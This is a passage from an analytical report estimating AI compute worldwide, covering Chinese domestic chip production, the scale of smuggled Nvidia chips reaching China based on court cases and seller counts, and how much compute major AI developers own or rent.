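The uncounted designers shipped about 720,000 cards, 44% of the Chinese total. Other sources confirm that several of them sell in volume. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts at least nine Chinese makers with more than 10,000 chips shipped or ordered. China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* names Moore Threads, Enflame, Sunrise and Tsingmicro among the smaller ones. It also quotes people close to Alibaba who said that T-Head had shipped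 several hundred thousand chips in total, many of them to Alibaba's own cloud. Like Google's TPUs, the chips that went to Alibaba's cloud don't appear in sales revenue.

Converting these cards to H100e takes some guesswork. CSIS describes T-Head's main chip, the Zhenwu 810E, as supposedly comparable to Nvidia's H20, which is 0.15 H100e. The uncounted cards would provide about 0.11 million H100e if they all matched an H20, and about 0.25 million if they all matched a 910B. That would add roughly a fifth to two-fifths to the 0.56 million H100e that Huawei and Cambricon sold in 2025, but about 1% to the world total. The allowance of 0.1 to 2.0 million H100e for designs that Epoch AI doesn't cover already includes these cards, so adding them again would count them twice.

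The lower end looks more likely. IDC seems to count cheaper cards than Epoch AI does, since it credits Nvidia with 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, about four times the number of H20s implied by Epoch AI's sales table for that year. Some of the difference may be chips that reached China without appearing as sales there. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* also supports the lower end. It forecasts 2.12 million "high-end" Chinese chips in 2026, up 136%, which implies only 0.9 million in 2025. If Huawei made about 800,000 of those, DIGITIMES does not count most of the other makers' 2025 cards as high-end.

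### What counts as Chinese

IDC's figures give Chinese vendors 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, but that is a share by brand. Epoch AI cites a teardown in which analysts opened a 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, another Korean company. Using Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, the size of China's "domestic" output depends heavily on the definition:

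- Huawei designed the chip: 1.5 million chips, 880,000 H100e
- The chip also has Chinese memory of some kind: 990,000 chips, 500,000 H100e
- The chip also has Chinese HBM: 240,000 chips, 120,000 H100e

The middle figure assumes that CXMT makes the memory for every 950PR. Even the smallest figure may include some foreign parts, because SMIC may not have made every die.

The first definition is the right one for counting how much compute exists and where it is, since a 910C works equally well whoever made its memory. The narrower definitions matter for forecasts. A government that wants to know how many chips China could make if no foreign components got through should start from the 120,000 H100e, then decide how much of the 950PR's 380,000 to add. The 2025 figure of 530,000 would be a poor starting point because most of those chips contained parts that Huawei can no longer buy legally.

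### Software and the gap between rated and real speed

The H100e doesn't account for software, which probably keeps Huawei's chips further below their rated speed than Nvidia's. Developers program Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, which Epoch AI judges to be years behind CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

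The effect is hard to estimate, but software can make a very large difference even on identical hardware. In SemiAnalysis tests cited by Epoch AI, each GPU in one Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second with one inference program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed per user. If Ascend chips achieved half as large a share of their rated speed as Nvidia chips do, Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 would do the work of 440,000. That would be a larger change than the difference between 1.1 million and 1.5 million chips.

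The penalty may shrink. Chinese AI developers are short of compute, so they have good reason to find and report faults in CANN, and Huawei has released much of it as open source. The 950 can also run code written in CUDA's style, which earlier Ascends could not.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips at high speed, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack, and its next system is to link 8,192. In the larger system, data moving between distant chips must cross shared links that can become congested, so the benefit depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. An analyst would need the bandwidth between distant chips to work out how much of the rated speed the system can reach in practice, but Huawei has not published it.

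## Estimating how many chips are smuggled to China

Vendors' sales figures already include smuggled chips. Correcting for smuggling therefore does not change the total of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, but it reassigns some of them from other countries to China.

Nvidia's breakdown of sales by country can't show how many chips are smuggled to China. In the financial year to January 2025 it billed $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, as Caro (2026) noted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Nvidia said that customers centralise their invoices in Singapore, so the difference does not measure smuggling. The company now sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which is no better a guide to where the chips are.

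Diversion usually begins when a company outside China orders servers, presents itself as their final user and passes them on. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) distinguishes two main forms. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, a working cloud company buys large quantities directly from server builders or chip makers and diverts some of what it buys. In both, chips leave the legitimate supply chain and reach buyers in China, so analysts can estimate the flow at either end. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines estimates from both ends.

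### The reported cases

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports of an audit |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Singapore fraud case |
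| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 | Court cases and press reports |
| Total given by Epoch AI | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The rows don't quite add up to the totals because the larger figures are approximate. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nine-tenths of the H100e, so most of the uncertainty about the list comes from them.

The Super Micro figure starts from dollars. In March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The press release does not name the manufacturer, but press reports identify it as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of its servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Epoch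 AI takes this to be 80,000 chips, half of them B200s and half Hoppers:

40,000 × 2.53 + 40,000 × 1.0 = 141,000 H100e

The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers the company bought. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, so Epoch AI draws a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion each time it runs its model. Prosecutors give a dollar value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers did. That would be about 29,000 H100e at the same mix of chips.

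Electricity demand provides a rough check on whether servers are running where their buyer is based. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Bloomberg identified the buyer of $2.5 billion worth of servers as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred, so it seems unlikely that one little-known firm could have run them there. The comparison does not show where the servers went instead.

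Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, when such rentals were generally legal. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and located about 86,000 of the chips. The 50,000 in the table are the rest, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none, some or all of them went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald points out that Nvidia did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

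### Dividing by the share that comes to light

The reported cases leave out every scheme that nobody has noticed, and they include allegations that may turn out to be false. The diversion estimate adjusts for both:

smuggled H100e = reported H100e × share that holds up / share detected

Epoch AI sets the share that holds up at 80%, with a 90% interval of 61–94%, and the share detected at about 25%. With the midpoints of its ranges for the two largest cases, and every other case in full, the calculation goes as follows:

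- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 55,500
- Ten other cases: 28,000
- Total: about 190,000
- After the accuracy adjustment: 190,000 × 0.8 = 152,000
- After the detection adjustment: 152,000 / 0.25 = about 610,000 H100e

The full model has a median of 530,000. With the same two adjustments, that median implies about 166,000 H100e from the reported cases, compared with 190,000 in the hand calculation. Epoch AI says it allowed for some doubt about each case, while the hand calculation allows for none about the ten smaller ones, which may explain part of the gap.

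Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips, so the researchers drew on rates for other offences, including 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. They argue that chip diversion is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable for a scheme run by one group through one company, as prosecutors describe the Super Micro case, but less convincing for small sellers who move a few dozen chips at a time.

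The choice of rate matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Share detected | Smuggled H100e by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The table includes rows for both 60% and 80% because Epoch AI gives two upper ends for its range. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80%, while a note gives 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. That median is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, which suggests the model used the narrower range at some stage. The published interval for the diversion side, 180,000 to 1.6 million, seems to fit the wider range better. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, since both ranges start at 10%.

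### Counting sellers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of the chips, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have them. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

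Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It uses 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider 20 to 200 for 2025, when newspapers reported less about them. Each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1,600, but a few very large sellers would pull the average up to about 2,700. The researchers then assume that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that the remaining buyers arrange their own imports:

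- 2024: 75 sellers × 2,700 / 0.82 = 247,000 chips
- 2025: 63 sellers × 2,700 / 0.82 = 207,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes a mix of chip models that averages 0.94 H100e per smuggled chip in 2024 and 1.71 in 2025, after Blackwell chips became available. This puts the total for the two years at about 590,000 H100e. The full model gives 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It also allows for much larger sellers, moving up to 40,000 chips a year, between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months, and that one reseller accounted for about $400 million.

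The evidence for these inputs is anecdotal. Reporters spoke to 25 of the distributors in one investigation and 11 in the other. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same chips.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI combines the two sides by averaging a random draw from each, giving more weight to diversion because its cases come with specific quantities. The result is a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

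The combined median is closer to the resale side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000, even though diversion has more weight. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging draws from them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval because it treats the two sides as independent measurements whose errors partly cancel. They are not fully independent, since five cases appear in both lists of evidence and Super Micro servers came up repeatedly in the Financial Times's reporting on resellers. If the model instead picked one side at random for each run, the median would be around 600,000 and the interval roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

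The correction for smuggling is small relative to the world total but large relative to China's. The licensed Nvidia chips and the Huawei and Cambricon chips counted so far come to about 1.1 million H100e for the years to 2025. That figure excludes chips from smaller Chinese designers and any that China bought before the controls began.

| Smuggled H100e | Share of world total | Share of China's compute |
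|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5% | 21% |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 37% |
| 1.6 million | 8% | 59% |

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling also grew quickly, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. It divides the 2024 total between quarters based on Nvidia's H100 production a quarter earlier, which puts 18% of the smuggled chips in the first quarter and 33% in the last.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

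In June 2025, CNAS published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the estimate to 2025. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's versions of both and gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
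|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total for the two years is almost 50% higher than the CNAS estimate for 2024 and the ChinaTalk estimate for 2025 combined. About half of the difference comes from assuming more chips and the rest from assuming faster ones. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, against about 67% for CNAS. For 2025, it assumes roughly equal numbers of Hoppers and Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The Super Micro charges and the Financial Times's reporting both suggest that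 a large share of the chips were Blackwells.

The general agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence, because they share many inputs. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 is a projection from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and its usual sales per seller from CNAS. CNAS and Epoch AI also draw on the same press reports, including reports of orders worth $120 million and $103 million. Two of Epoch AI's rows, at $140 million and $250 million, add up to the $390 million in the Singapore case that CNAS cites. The main new inputs in Epoch AI's estimate are Super Micro, Megaspeed and the detection rate.

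CNAS found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. The total implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and stock on sale at one moment does not measure a year's imports. A Chinese start-up founder separately guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s.

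### A check from customs records

Customs statistics don't depend on indictments or sellers. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such a gap would arise if exporters hid shipments that importers had no reason to hide.

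At the price and mix of chips in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. Chinese buyers often pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers. If importers declared these higher prices, the estimate would drop to 90,000–120,000 H100e.

That estimate covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total of 660,000. It would be harder to reconcile with the total of 190,000 that comes from assuming 80% detection, because Malaysia alone would then account for at least half of all smuggling. But the two countries' statistics may also differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods that pass through Malaysia without counting as its exports, and the import figure includes servers without AI chips.

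### Allegations and admissions by December 2026

Investigators and reporters have added a good deal since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, but courts have confirmed little of it.

| Claim | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s | Epoch AI cites a plea deal for their arrival in China |
| Conspiracy to divert Super Micro servers | One defendant has pleaded guilty; the co-founder denies the charges |
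| At least $510 million of those servers reached China in spring 2025 | Allegation |
| Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China | Suspicion; Megaspeed denies it |
| Aperia's chief executive ran a smuggling operation | Charged in Singapore; he has pleaded not guilty |
| A network of companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China | Press report citing two people |

The broker in the Super Micro case pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder maintains his innocence, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The plea makes it very likely that some servers were diverted, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5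 billion worth of servers reached China.

On 8 December prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment, which adds a Chinese businessman and alleges that the conspirators diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, its customers and others (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). The businessman and the Taiwan manager are at large, and the co-founder awaits trial (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)).

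In another case from March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) alleges that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand. An attempted purchase like this adds to the count of smuggled chips only if the chips reached China.

In November 2026, Bloomberg described a network of Chinese companies with smuggled chips and links to a former Megaspeed executive (Moon 2026, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*). According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings appear to show that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

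### Nvidia's statements and its checks on buyers

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that one of the company's Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Three American news organisations had published investigations of smuggling in 2024. After the Super Micro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether such remarks had misled officials deciding on chip licences for China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). Nvidia replied that diversion was "a losing proposition" because it does not service diverted systems (Tom's Hardware, *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*).

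By October 2026 Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Whether that is fair depends on what smuggling is compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips account for about 5% of the H100 equivalents Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, with an interval of 2% to 12%, but the same chips make up more than a third of China's compute.

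Huang first acknowledged smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. This fits his denial in May 2025 if he learned of it later, but Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him in her opening statement of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

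In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through other companies, so this does not rule out diversion by those companies or their customers. Huang also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. A month earlier, he had said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

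Several reports suggest that Nvidia's checks on buyers were weak. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in them. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023 with no customers and no record of running data centres, and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. Audits can also miss smuggling. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China.

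Huang gave the senators no figure for diverted chips. McGuire considers that figure the most important thing the hearings could have established, and calls Huang's answers about sales to Megaspeed evasive. Congress may learn more from other witnesses. Senators have raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

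### Updating the estimate with new cases

The new indictment raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some servers twice, once under Super Micro and once under Megaspeed. Epoch AI treated the two as separate because Megaspeed's known suppliers were Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Super Micro row, the hand calculation would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. But servers that went to China through another company's orders may never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records, in which case they would not be among the 50,000 missing chips and would not have been counted twice.

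Megaspeed affects the estimate even without any overlap. The hand calculation also gives 430,000 if none of the missing chips went to China, and about 780,000 if all of them did.

The report of 240,000 chips is harder to include in the estimate. The Information, citing two people who know the former Megaspeed executive, reported that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. That is about $31,000 a chip, the same as in the Super Micro case. With the same mix of models, the shipments would amount to some 420,000 H100e. Some or all of these chips were already counted in the undetected three-quarters, so finding them raises the detection rate as well as the number of reported cases. It would therefore be a mistake to add them to the list and divide by 25% again, for a total of about 2 million.

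Suppose instead that the total of 660,000 is right and the reported shipments are real, separate from the other cases and complete by the end of 2025. Together with the 152,000 H100e left from the earlier cases after the accuracy adjustment, investigators and reporters would then have found about 570,000 H100e, or 87% of all smuggled compute. The same assumptions also put a ceiling on what was known in April:

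157,000 / (157,000 + 240,000) = 40% of chips

A detection rate of 60% or 80% in April would therefore be too high, and the low end of Epoch AI's interval would be too low. The assumptions are shaky, though. Grunewald notes that nobody knows how many of the 240,000 chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, and some of the chips may have moved in 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported other analysts' much higher claim of up to 1.5 million smuggled chips, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval is about 1.1 million chips, although it covers only the period to December 2025. The claimed chip count and power draw are also hard to reconcile if many of the chips are recent. At the 1,700 watts that Epoch AI allows for a TPU v7 and its surrounding equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 880,000 chips. Older chips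 such as the H100 use less power, so a fleet made up mostly of those could come closer to 1.5 million.

There is no comparable estimate for 2026. Epoch AI thought the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow, and since 16 November the United States has required licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But demand may have increased smuggling, since licensed H200 sales to China were far below what the rules allowed before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

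## Finding who uses rented and resold capacity

Unlike a chip smuggled across a border, a rented chip stays where its owner installed it. To find out who uses it, an analyst has to look beyond the chip makers' accounts to power disclosures, cloud contracts and share prospectuses.

### One chip in three companies' figures

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out. At the end of 2025 it reported 850 megawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 497,000 Nvidia chips, or 781,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). CoreWeave identifies its biggest customers only by letter in its accounts, but Epoch AI is almost certain that the top two in early 2026 were Microsoft, with 45% of revenue, and OpenAI, with 20%. If Microsoft's share of the chips matched its share of revenue, it was renting about 350,000 H100e.

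Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's main suppliers. If it passed on to OpenAI everything it rented from CoreWeave, the same chips would count towards CoreWeave's 850 megawatts, Microsoft's cloud capacity and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Adding the three figures would then overstate the world total by 700,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to China. The real overlap is probably smaller, but neither company publishes how much capacity Microsoft passes on.

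At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site, Oracle buys the compute, and OpenAI uses it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Blackwell chips for Abilene, which would be about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of those chips were in place by September 2025. It also notes that 400,000 chips should cost about $20 billion, so the reported sum may cover a larger expansion or other equipment.

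Nvidia books revenue when it sells chips to Oracle and the neoclouds, and its cloud division reportedly runs on capacity that it rents back from them. Its researchers also use neocloud chips for work that includes the Nemotron language models. A sales count correctly includes these chips once, but an analyst who then added "Nvidia's cloud" as a separate fleet would count them twice. Epoch AI knows of no very large data centre that Nvidia owns.

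In its annual report, Nvidia attributes a meaningful amount of revenue to "one AI research and deployment company" that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself with the same phrase. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents would be about 13% of all the Nvidia compute sold by the end of 2025.

### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI avoids double counting by assigning each chip to one owner and estimating use separately. It credits over 60% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) and just over 5% to Chinese firms. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to China as a whole.

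Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia doesn't publish what each company buys. For most of 2025, it told investors that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes that this includes chips they bought through server makers, which matters because so much hardware is sold that way. Taiwanese customers provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre sales to them ended up with American and European companies.

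Epoch AI divides the revenue among the large buyers using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because, at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which is implausible for a company that was rapidly expanding its AI data centres.

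Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is bigger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, their revenue share needs multiplying by:

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With *h* at 50% and *d* at 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. For Google, whose share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about 9% in 2025, the calculation runs as follows:

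- Nvidia compute sold outside China: 13 million − 0.4 million = 12.6 million H100e
- Google's share: 12.6 million × 0.09 = 1.13 million
- Adjusted for the discount: 1.13 million × 1.045 = 1.18 million

Epoch AI's model gives 1.23 million. Adding 3.73 million H100e of TPUs brings Google to about 5 million, a quarter of the world total.

Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, over 3 million H100e, remains after subtracting the holdings of the five large companies, CoreWeave and xAI, and official sales to China. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this remainder, but dozens of neoclouds may hold most of it.

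### OpenAI from gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity added each year has the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold shortly before.

The conversion needs the power that each chip uses together with its share of the server, plus 14% for other computing equipment such as network switches:

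- Hopper: 1,275 watts × 1.14 = 1,453 watts for 1.0 H100e
- Blackwell (GB200): 1,833 watts × 1.14 = 2,090 watts for 2.53 H100e

In the model, OpenAI's fleet has about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell by the end of 2025. Together, one Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers use 4,240 watts and provide 4.01 H100e. Epoch AI also raises OpenAI's figure of 1,900 megawatts to 1,950, mainly because it thinks the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

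1,950 megawatts / 4,240 watts × 4.01 = 1.84 million H100e

The full model gives a lower figure, 1.74 million, partly because it includes some old A100s and counts the later B300s separately. B300s use more power than the GB200 for the same 8-bit speed.

The mix of Hoppers and Blackwells matters because a megawatt of Blackwells provides about 1,210 H100e and a megawatt of Hoppers only 690. OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100e with Hoppers alone and 2.4 million with Blackwells alone. The mix depends on the delay between sale and installation, since a longer delay means fewer Blackwells were running by December.

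OpenAI's power figure may also include cooling and other losses, although data-centre companies usually quote only the power of the computing equipment. If it does, the computing equipment would use less power than the figure suggests, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the figure includes these losses, partly because OpenAI would then have just over 1 million H100e, which looks too low for its spending. The estimate from cloud spending agrees well with the estimate from power for the end of 2025, but less well for the end of 2024, when it is 506,000 H100e against 384,000 from power.

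### The other four developers

In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had probably been below 4 million H100e when 2025 ended. The September users series supports that, with medians that add up to 3.5 million, and extends the estimate to the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta:

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
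| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centres |

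The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, 38% of the compute running if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six months.

Anthropic's figure rests on an odd source. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own capacity. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide 977. That gives an average of about 865:

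1,377 megawatts × 865 = 1.19 million H100e

OpenAI had a reason to describe Anthropic in a way that suited OpenAI, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips. Amazon's data centres in Indiana and Mississippi alone account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million is believable.

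For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e and takes off the chips that were not yet running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, which includes some of DeepMind's own products for companies. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

- Running: 4.98 million × 0.69 = 3.42 million
- DeepMind's share: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46%
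- DeepMind's compute: 3.42 million × 0.46 = 1.58 million

Meta also needs chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory gets about half of the company's running compute, but admits that this split is "vibe-sy". These two estimates don't show whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, although Google owned far more than OpenAI rented.

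Contracts signed in 2026 have made estimates based on cloud spending less reliable. Anthropic now rents all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October, while continuing to rent its own TPUs to Anthropic. If the SpaceX chips are Blackwells, Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long-term contracts in August 2025. An analyst who converted Google's payments at the 2025 price would credit it with about three times as many chips as it is getting.

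### Chinese firms renting chips abroad

According to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, Chinese firms rent a lot of compute abroad, which was legal until the United States began to require licences for it in November 2026. But Epoch AI's ownership figures don't measure cloud sales, and none of the five developers is Chinese.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes Chinese firms' rental of computing power in third countries from their rental inside the United States. The evidence for third countries is solid. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign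 cloud services. There is much less information about domestic rental. Tan thinks it probably happens too, but that Chinese firms prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

Two of the contracts in the table below come from Tan. The Financial Times reported the other three, and its findings appear in Dina's *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026) and *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (2026), and in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Nscale is a British cloud company.

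| User | Provider | Chips | Reported value | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | An Indonesian company | 2,300 Blackwells | not reported | 6,000 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, in Norway | 2,304 B200s | not reported | 6,000 |
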